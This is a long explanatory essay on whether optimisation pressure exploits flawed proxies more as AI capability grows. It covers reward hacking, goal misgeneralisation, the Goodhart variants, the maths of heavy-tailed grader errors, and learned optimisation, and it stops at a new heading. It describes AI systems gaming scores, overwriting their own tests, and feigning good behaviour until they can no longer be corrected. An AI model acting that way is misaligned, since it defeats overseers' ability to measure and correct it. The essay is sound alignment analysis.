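# Does Optimisation Pressure on AI Systems Grow More Severe and More Varied as Capabilities Increase?

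## What the claim says and how to measure optimisation pressure

Developers build modern AI systems largely by scoring what the systems do and making high-scoring behaviour more common. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The grader may be a suite of automatic tests, a learned model or a person. Developers also use scores outside training, such as when they release the version of a model that does better on benchmarks, or have a model write a hundred answers and keep the one with the highest score.

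The true objective is what the designers or users want. It is usually too expensive or too vague to score directly, so the grader scores a measurable proxy instead. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some everyday proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the gap between proxy and objective is unavoidable, because nobody can translate a developer's intent perfectly into a formal objective, and even if somebody could, errors in training would push the system off target.

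An imperfect proxy can still be useful, but a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Marks normally track knowledge, but students with a strong enough incentive to get good marks may cheat, which raises their marks without improving their knowledge. In machine learning, optimising the proxy typically improves the true objective for a while and then starts to damage it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls the damaging stage overoptimisation.

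Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours outputs, behaviours or models that score higher on some measure. Capability is how well a system can do tasks when it tries. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, gets it to do the task well. Pressure and capability are different quantities, since a developer can train a weak model hard to score well on a bad proxy, or take a strong model and barely optimise it.

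The claim is that as AI systems become more capable, optimisation pressure exploits flaws in proxies more severely and comes from more sources, which keeps creating new routes to misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the true objective).

### A flawed reward and a wrong goal

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of a flawed proxy, an RL agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed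 into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

This is specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but doesn't achieve its purpose. It is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward or a test score. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explains the boat's behaviour as a result of reward shaping, in which designers add small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Here the added rewards changed which behaviour was optimal, and the agent learned that behaviour.

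A second kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the reward is correct. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent ran and jumped as skilfully as before but generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

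To find out what the agent had learned instead, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward, gave about the same estimates whether or not a coin was visible. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, later found signs that an agent of this kind does not represent the coin internally. So "goal" here describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues deliberately define it without requiring an inner representation of a goal or a desire to reach it.

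Raw success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that runs right will often bump into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may arise only because the standard agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Correcting the reward would fix the boat's behaviour. If the designers rewarded only finishing the race, circling in the lagoon would earn nothing and further training would remove it, though the new reward might have some other flaw. In CoinRun, the reward already matches exactly what the designers wanted. But on every training level, getting the coin and running to the right lead to the same place and earn the same 10 points, so the reward doesn't favour either behaviour. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's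 behaviour by changing the training levels instead of the reward, placing the coin at random in just 2% of them.

They also point out that an agent gaming its reward scores well on it, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained for. A developer who could keep computing the reward after release would therefore notice the CoinRun failure but not the boat's reward gaming. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for specification gaming to be strong, but the known examples of goal misgeneralisation to be sparse and open to interpretation.

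### Pressure on a system and pressure from it

In both games, the pressure acted on the agent, as a training algorithm tried out behaviours and strengthened the ones that scored. A trained system can also exert pressure on the world when it searches possible plans for one that leads to a favoured result.

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) makes a closely related distinction between selection and control. A selection process generates a candidate, gets feedback on it and tries again, and only the final choice counts. Demski's prototype of a control process is a heat-seeking missile, which gets only one path through the world and changes its remaining options with every adjustment. One kind of process often contains the other. A chess program has to play one game well, which is control, but it does so by examining many moves internally, which is selection. Engineers also often use selection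 to find good controllers, for example when they train a neural network to steer a robot.

The distinction matters here because ending one kind of pressure does not end the other. A developer can stop training, and the system can go on searching for plans every time somebody uses it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a planner with two learned parts, one that predicts what will happen next and one that estimates how good the result is. Suppose the second part is biased. Improving the first part then makes matters worse, because the system now plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Nobody has trained it any harder on a faulty score; it has only become better at prediction. (Some researchers expect training to produce such planners without anyone designing them, as learned optimisers.)

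Pressure from a system is also harder to measure. In selection, the candidates and the score are explicit, so one can compare the winner with a random draw. A control process follows only one path, so any estimate of its pressure depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise.

### Measuring the pressure

An early proposal measures optimisation by how small a target a process hits. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes ranking all possible outcomes by preference, finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and taking the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good, the result represents 10 bits of optimisation. A reader pointed out in a comment under the essay that this measures the power visible in the result, whereas "pressure" usually refers to the effort that went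 into the search. A more capable searcher may hit the same small target with less effort.

For systems that produce text, researchers mostly use the KL divergence, which measures how far an optimised distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. It is the average, over outputs y from the optimised system, of

log [ probability of y after optimisation / probability of y before ].

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place. This is directly linked to Yudkowsky's count, because drawing outputs until one lands in a chosen set gives a KL divergence equal to the negative logarithm of that set's original probability. A set with a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits.

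The cleanest case is best-of-n: draw n candidate outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Rank all possible outputs by score and let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For an ordinary draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The best of n draws falls below a given point t only if all n draws do, which has probability tⁿ, so the winner's position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/n, and the result is

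KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That comes to about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which is still only about 10 nats. Each tenfold increase in samples adds a little over 2 nats, so increasing this kind of pressure soon takes a lot of compute.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which earlier papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound on the true divergence. For a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely and one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, because best-of-n can do no more than pick the better output every time. The formula, however, keeps growing with n. It is nearly exact when the same output rarely turns up twice among the n draws, which is a fair assumption for long answers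 but not for yes-or-no questions.

A bigger limitation is that nats do not compare well across methods. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting any score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly. They conclude that KL divergence is a usable scale within one method but should not be used to compare methods. KL divergence also leaves out the quality of the grader. The harm done by a given number of nats depends on the grader's errors and in particular, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows, on whether those errors are heavy-tailed (rare but enormous).

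Other measures are rougher. Training steps are easy to count, but a step may change a model a lot or hardly at all. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of RL steps when nothing constrained it. Another measure is the range of policies (rules for choosing actions) that a system can search. Capability affects this measure most directly, since an agent too clumsy to keep circling in the lagoon could never have collected those points. But a wide range only puts an exploit within reach and doesn't show that anything favours it.

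In small artificial environments, researchers can set optimisation pressure directly. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents with a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by a number α, and defined optimisation pressure as e^(−α). When α is large, the pressure is near 0. As α shrinks towards 0, the pressure approaches 1 and the agent comes closer to maximising the proxy reward alone.

### Four parts of the claim

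"More severe and more varied" bundles together several statements that need different evidence:

- **A given flaw does more harm under more pressure.** The test is to keep the proxy fixed, turn up the pressure and watch the true objective.
- **Exploitation becomes more frequent as capability rises.** The relevant number is the exploit rate, the share of test runs in which a system games the scoring.
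- **Pressure arises from more sources.** A system's own planning, for example, may come on top of the pressure from its training reward.
- **These effects outrun countermeasures.** Graders, monitoring and limits on training improve as well, so the question is which side improves faster.

Optimisation pressure can increase without causing the failure it is expected to cause. Karwowski and colleagues built many small worlds (grids, cliffs, trees, random networks of states), paired a true reward with proxies at varying distances from it, and increased the pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That is a lot of failures, but in most of the experiments harder optimisation of a flawed proxy did not produce the drop. The percentage depends on which worlds and rewards they sampled, so it is not a forecast for language models.

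Severity and frequency can also change independently. Rogero reports that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do it more often. A model that games one task in a thousand by breaking into the grader's server may well be worse than one that hard-codes the expected answer in one task out of ten. New sources of pressure need not cause more harm if developers find a countermeasure for each. But countermeasures could become inadequate even at a constant exploit rate if the exploits become harder to spot or people give the systems more consequential work.

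Researchers take roughly three positions on how capability affects optimisation pressure. Some think the pressure worsens with capability. Ngo and colleagues, for example, argue that correct rewards become harder to specify as systems produce more complex outputs and get better at exploiting mistakes. Others think capability helps alignment, because a system that knows more about people can better infer what they meant. Similarly, OpenAI suggested in 2016 that an agent trained on many games might work out that the goal of a race is to finish. A third group thinks developers set the pressure, since they choose what to optimise and how hard, and can use methods like the one Laidlaw (2025) proposes in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, which optimises the proxy while keeping the system close to a reference behaviour.

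## The argument that stronger optimisation makes a flawed objective more harmful

Selecting for high scores also selects for mistakes that raise scores. If a grader badly overrates one answer in a thousand, a single answer picked at random will almost never be an overrated one, but the top-rated answer out of a thousand probably will be. The theoretical case for rising severity builds on this effect, and it depends on whether a stronger search can leave people worse off than no search at all, or only wastes effort on such mistakes.

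### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so a candidate with an outstanding score probably has both real merit and some luck. This affects every inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless. If merit and noise follow normal distributions with the same spread, luck accounts for half of a high score on average. As the score rises, the gap between score and merit widens, but merit rises too. A basketball team that picks players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will miss the best players but still do better than a team that picks at random.

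Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed to measure. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

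In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal, like a teacher who raises marks without teaching anything. Gao and colleagues describe a version for language models. Suppose longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers run long. If a grader has learned to reward length, optimising against it will produce longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart in their experiments, because their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. They warned that the curves they measured might no longer hold once models could do so.

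More pressure widens the regressional gap without reversing the gains. Extremal failure occurs only under strong pressure. Causal and adversarial failures depend at least as much on capability as on pressure, since a system has to find a way to change the score directly or to predict how the grader will react.

### Light and heavy tails

A simple model makes the line between harmless and harmful cases exact. Write

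U = V + X,

where U is the proxy score, V the true value and X the grader's error. To optimise is to accept only candidates with U ≥ t, and to optimise harder is to raise t. The quantity to watch is E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value of the candidates that pass.

The effect of stronger optimisation depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(ax) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive a. Power laws (for example, where P(X > x) falls like 1/x³) and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

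*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves two opposite results for errors that are independent of V:

- If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and V has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit as t rises.
- If the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, a slightly stronger condition) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then E[V | U ≥ t] falls back to E[V], the average with no optimisation at all.

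A high score requires some combination of true value and error, and most candidates that reach one have the most likely combination. Suppose true value V and error X are independent and both standard normal. The probability density for a score of 10 made up of 5 from each is proportional to e⁻²⁵, compared with e⁻⁵⁰ for all 10 from one of them. Selection therefore raises both. If X instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 draws, while a standard normal V exceeds 10 about once in 10²³. Almost every candidate that passes a high threshold then does so because of a huge error, and its true value is ordinary.

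Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, find the same split for best-of-n when true value has a maximum. With independent normal errors, the winner's true value approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors (a two-sided exponential) it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average, though sometimes very slowly. In their simulations up to n = 512, errors from Student's t-distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom produced a clear downturn in true value. With 30, which still counts as heavy-tailed, true value rose throughout.

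In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when optimising the proxy further is useless and strong when it is harmful. They distinguish the two by the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring candidates, which is near zero in the weak form and negative in the strong form. When true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, exponentially distributed error in the proxy produces the weak form. Power-law error produces the strong form, and true value rises as optimisation increases, then drops sharply back to where it began.

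Two graders that look equally accurate on average can differ greatly in how much optimisation pressure they withstand, depending on how their errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when a proxy has an overall correlation of ρ with true value and its errors are thick-tailed, selection can start to do harm once the selected fraction is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). For ρ = 0.99, that limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed instead, their formula puts the limit for ρ = 0.99 at roughly the top one in 50 billion.

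The word "catastrophic" could mislead here, however. As long as the error is independent of V, a candidate with a higher V is always at least as likely to pass the threshold, so the candidates that pass can't be worse on average than a random draw. Independent heavy-tailed error eliminates the gains of moderate optimisation, but it doesn't make the average outcome worse than it would be with no optimisation. A worse outcome would require some further flaw.

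### Why a small KL divergence does not prevent this

Developers often penalise KL divergence from the original model during RL, hoping that the grader will remain reliable if the system's behaviour changes little. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an enormous average proxy score with almost no divergence.

The construction is short. Pick a high score t, and shift the policy so that it produces outputs scoring above t with probability c/t. Each of those outputs scores at least t, so together they add at least c to the average. The cost in KL divergence is about

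(c/t) · log [ (c/t) / P(U > t) ],

where P(U > t) is the original probability of such a score. If the scores have an exponential tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows in proportion to t, which cancels the t in the denominator. Raising the average by 10 then costs about 10 nats wherever t lies, as much divergence as taking the best of 60,000 samples. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t increases. For scores that exceed x with probability 1/x³, adding at least 10 to the average costs 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000.

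In that last case, the policy behaves normally 99,999 times out of 100,000 and the other time produces something that scores over a million. If the true value V is light-tailed, so small a divergence can barely change it, even though the system has improved enormously as measured by the proxy.

Training may not find such policies, even though they exist. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers it more likely that an ordinary KL penalty lets both the score and the divergence grow, in which case V may grow as well. Its analysis suggests that a fixed cap on divergence is worse. Once scores are very large, a policy under such a cap gains more by making rare exploits more extreme, which lowers quality everywhere else, than by making them rarer.

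Best-of-n is less exposed because it needs a great many samples to concentrate probability on one extreme output. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that if the tail of the reward distribution falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, the selected output's reward grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). Many heavy-tailed distributions meet that condition, though power laws do not.

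### A scoring bug, step by step

As an example with realistic sample sizes, suppose the value V of an answer is standard normal, so a random answer is worth 0 on average. The grader reports V correctly, except that a bug adds 100 points to one candidate in 1,000 at random. Someone then uses this grader for best-of-n sampling.

The probability that no candidate has the bug is 0.999ⁿ, and in that case the best of the n candidates wins. If any candidate has the bug, one that has it wins, because the bug's 100 points outweigh any real difference in quality. If exactly one candidate has it, the winner's true value is 0 on average. If several have it, the best of them wins.

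| n | Chance that the bug decides the winner | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average true value | Average true value without the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 11.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 64.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 101.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

At n = 1,000, for example, there is a 36.8% chance that no candidate has the bug. The winner is then worth 3.24 on average, which contributes 1.19 to the expected true value. Choosing among several candidates with the bug contributes another 0.18. Expected true value peaks at about 2.3 near n = 140, while the proxy score keeps rising with n. Making the bug worth 10 points instead of 100 would change almost nothing, because 10 points already outweigh the real differences between candidates.

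The last row reflects a recovery in true value, which falls to about 0.9 near n = 2,500 and then rises to 1.5 at n = 10,000 and 2.5 at n = 100,000. By then dozens of candidates have the bug, so the 100 points cancel out and selection among them favours true value again. This agrees with the theorem, because an error that never exceeds 100 is light-tailed. But the theorem describes what happens as optimisation increases without limit, and a developer who stops at n = 2,500 has lost most of the gain available at n = 140.

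The bug is also hard to notice in advance. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking can change the best-of-n result by at most nδ times the range of true values. A defect in the top thousandth therefore stays almost invisible until n approaches 1,000. They advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of samples they have tested.

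### When errors go with low value

In the example, the bug affects good and bad answers alike. Suppose instead that only one kind of answer triggers it, such as code that overwrites its own tests instead of doing the task, and that this kind of answer is worth −3. At n = 100, the winning answer is still worth about 2.0 on average. At n = 1,000 it is worth −0.7, and at n = 10,000 almost exactly −3. The average value no longer recovers as n increases, and strong optimisation now does worse than picking an answer at random.

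Dependence of this kind can do damage even without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose scores both follow normal distributions. Correct answers score higher on average (μc > μw), but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out (σw > σc). The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one at around

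n* = exp [ (μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)² ].

If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. Doubling the gap between the averages raises n* to about 3,000. A better grader can therefore greatly delay the failure without removing it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which optimising the proxy drives true value to minus infinity. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail gets thicker as true value falls.

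Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the true value V and the error X are independent, and work through two cases. In the first, V and X are jointly normal and V varies more than X. True value then keeps rising with the threshold, whatever the correlation between V and X. They call this benign because the goal still improves, even though the proxy becomes less and less informative among the top candidates. In the second case, V is exponentially distributed, X follows a power law, and large errors tend to come with small true values. Optimisation then pushes V towards zero, its lowest possible value.

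In this linked case, a lighter tail makes the expected true value collapse faster. If the threshold is ten times the smallest possible error, the expected true value is about 1/100 when the error's density falls as 1/x³, but about 1/10,000 when it falls as 1/x⁵. An error of a given size is rarer with the lighter tail, so the link implies a lower true value. The rule that heavy tails are dangerous is therefore reliable only for errors that are independent of V.

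A light tail can also fail to deliver what it promises under independence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which V is standard normal and the error is zero, except when V lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with variance 4. The very highest scores then come from mediocre candidates with lucky errors. (The paper puts the limit of true value at 0. The highest scores actually favour candidates near the top of that range, so the limit should be 1, but either way it stops growing.)

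*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models, which are learned graders, by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences and searching for ones with extreme scores. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. The best sequence the search found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Yet Gao and colleagues had measured overoptimisation with reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that this happened because a grader's errors depend on the quality of the answers, and the answers it overrates most also tend to be worse. If so, light-tailed scores are not enough to show that a grader is safe to optimise.

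### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a different flaw, an objective that omits something people value. In the model, the world has several attributes and people are better off with more of each, but a resource constraint prevents all of them from increasing together. The objective rewards only some of the attributes.

As long as an attribute omitted from the objective is above its minimum, the optimiser can then reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

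Their example is a system that recommends content, where the designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16, and the objective counts only revenue and engagement. Early optimisation corrects the imbalance, and utility reaches 20 when all four are at 5. If optimisation continues to the end, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 and the other two fall to 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

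In this example the loss stops there, because pushing diversity below zero frees no more attention. The general theorem covers cases where neglecting an attribute always frees something. It guarantees that utility ends up below any level one cares to name, whichever optimisation algorithm the system uses, under these assumptions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states above any given utility form a compact set.) Diminishing returns can bring this about.
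- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
- The objective stays fixed, and the system optimises it all the way.

The guarantee no longer holds if people can revise the objective along the way or if the system holds the omitted attributes constant. It also depends on the objective giving the omitted attributes no weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that a realistic objective may be cruder than human values and still respond to every attribute.

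Cross and colleagues find that catastrophic objectives can exist in that case too. Their simplest model needs only one misrated state. Two trains approach a junction, and people rate the four possible switch settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that makes the trains crash, 0. An objective agrees with people on the first three but rates the crash at 1.0. Suppose the settings are equally likely at first, and optimisation of strength k multiplies each one's probability by e raised to k times the objective's rating, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Average human value is 0.50 with no optimisation, 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and nearly 0 at k = 50. The objective's error is the same throughout, but it hardly matters until optimisation is strong. The model does not show how often training would produce this error.

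In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more ambitious version of the argument, about objectives that depend only on outcomes. In their example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to suit that function, probably with disastrous results. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

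The assumptions already contain much of this conclusion. They are that the agent knows its environment well enough to find the true maximum, that nobody revises the objective, and that almost any outcome an arbitrary maximiser would choose is far worse than leaving things alone. A reader who doubts the last assumption has no reason to accept the result. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable outcomes, so even under these assumptions some optimisation of a flawed objective is better than none.

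### How general the argument is

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Carlsmith discusses the informal argument behind much of this work. The argument is that two sets of values may agree across familiar situations but diverge in the far larger space that extreme optimisation searches. Judged by the right values, the point in that space that the slightly wrong values rank best is then no better than a random one. Carlsmith says this does not conclusively show that the values have to be exactly right, because someone still has to explain when and why the two sets diverge.

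Carlsmith also notes that the argument applies however small the difference in values is. Taken at face value, it implies that any two people would each find the other's ideal world close to worthless. Carlsmith thinks a great many people's ideal worlds would be much better than that, which suggests that strong optimisation can still produce good outcomes despite at least some differences in values.

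The theorems supply part of the missing explanation, but they do not favour one side. They predict collapse for some kinds of error and guarantee improvement for others. *Take Goodhart Seriously* nevertheless argues that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The point about the breaking point seems right, and the bound on hidden defects supports it. The claim about the default is weaker. An error that fails to meet the conditions of a guarantee isn't thereby harmful, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's jointly normal case does without independence and still turns out well. When Gui and colleagues checked learned graders on real answers, they found few declines, all in code generation. (Those tests used 32 answers per question, however, far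 too few to expose a bug that affects one in a thousand.)

The tail theorems also leave out capability, since they are about thresholds and sample counts. Capability still matters because a capable system can find a rare exploit without a thousand blind attempts, for example by reading the grader's code. In the scoring bug example, this is like raising n from 100 to 1,000 without anybody deciding to optimise harder.

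But the capable system's ordinary answers should be better too. Suppose they are all worth 2 points more. If the bug affects answers at random, the capable system's winner at n = 1,000 is worth 3.4 on average, compared with 2.3 for the weaker system at n = 100, even though the bug now determines most of the winners. If exploiting the bug replaces doing the task and is still worth −3, the capable system's winner is worth about 0, compared with 2.0 for the weaker system.

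## The argument that pressure comes from more sources in more capable systems

The calculations above use a fixed setting with one proxy, one search process and one pool of candidates. The argument for growing variety is that the setting changes as systems become more capable. A more capable system has more ways to act and may search for ways to reach goals of its own. People also give it work in which more people and programs react to what it does.

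### Good behaviour that does not carry over

*Context disaster*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains how tests of a weak AI system could mislead developers who plan to make it more capable only if it behaves well. A context disaster occurs when a system is beneficial while weak but becomes harmful as it gains capability, even though it still makes decisions in the same way.

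The article's main example is an AI that programmers train to make people smile. At first the AI can do this only by performing its assigned jobs well. Later it gains control of some robots and finds that tickling people also works, so the programmers adjust its objective to rule that out. After learning more about people, it works out that heroin would produce far more happiness, as defined by its objective.

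A wider range of options is enough to cause this. Let U be the AI's objective and V what people value, with V = 0 if nobody runs the AI. Let π₁ be the policy that scores best on U among the few the AI can find at first, and π₂ the best among the many it can find later. A context disaster means that

E[V | π₁] > 0 but E[V | π₂] < 0.

U stays the same throughout. Extra options can never lower the best attainable U, but V can go either way.

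The AI may also notice that its aims differ from its makers'. In the example, it could predict that the programmers would edit its objective if it gave anyone heroin, and so behave well until they could no longer stop it. This is a treacherous turn, in which the programmers expect V to be positive while the AI expects it to be negative. Arbital quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with a person who promises to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion. Asking that person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't test their honesty, because a con man would hand them over too.

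In Arbital's remaining class, "revving into the red", more intense search pushes some part of the system into behaviour that nobody has tested. This requires no new options or deception. Suppose a system weighs theories about the world by their simplicity. During testing, it considers only ordinary theories. With more computing power, it reaches exotic theories in which its choices have enormous effects, and these come to dominate its decisions even though it gives them tiny probabilities.

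This is a good reason to distrust an early record of good behaviour, at least for a system that consistently maximises a fixed objective. It doesn't establish that later behaviour will be bad, since extra options help if U still matches V among them. The three classes depend on capability to different degrees. A treacherous turn requires a system that can predict how people would react to it, but even a fairly weak system gains options when someone connects it to a bank account.

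### Models that learn to search

Arbital also mentions that extra computing power might cause processes inside an AI to start planning for themselves. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) develops a version of this idea. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks may likewise be collections of useful habits that training has selected. But training could also find a network that runs its own search, which is learned optimisation.

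A simple model shows when training would favour this. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each needing a different policy, and training can supply P bits of optimisation in total. Learning a search that contributes x bits on every task costs f(x) of those bits. The rest goes into habits, which training has to tune separately for each kind of task. The optimisation available on any one task is then

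(P − f(x))/N + x.

As the number of kinds of task, N, grows, the habits for each kind get a smaller share, while the learned search helps with all of them. Take P = 10,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x². With 10 kinds of task, the learned search supplies 5 bits out of about 1,000 in the best split. With 100 kinds it supplies 50 out of 125, and with 1,000 kinds it supplies all 100.

In this model, the cause is the variety of tasks, and capability matters because a small network may be unable to represent a search at all. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* links capability to search more directly, through the tasks people want powerful AI to do. It argues that people can specify the result they want, such as a cure for cancer, but can't list the steps, and that the obstacles are too varied for a system to have memorised an answer to each.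 A system that can do such work must therefore be able to devise strategies for reaching an outcome. That seems right, but the search doesn't have to be learned. Chess programs use tree search that engineers wrote, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building search in reduces the benefit of learning it.

If a network does learn to search, its objective can differ from the one used in training because, as in CoinRun, different goals can earn the same reward. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows which of the two matters, but an agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light.

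Proxies can also take less reasoning to pursue than the real objective. Evolution selects for reproduction, but a child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

One of their examples depends on capability alone. A cleaning robot has learned the goal of minimising the amount of stuff in existence, and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well and scores well. Once it understands the world better, it stops cleaning. *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* describes a related difficulty: good goals have to rule out the power-seeking strategies that a system can think of, and a better reasoner will think of more of them. (Some researchers expect abilities to generalise abruptly to new areas while alignment does not,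 which they call a sharp left turn.)

Hubinger and colleagues call a large model capacity "both a blessing and a curse", because it makes learned search more likely but also lets a network represent the training objective more accurately.

### Different motives with the same score

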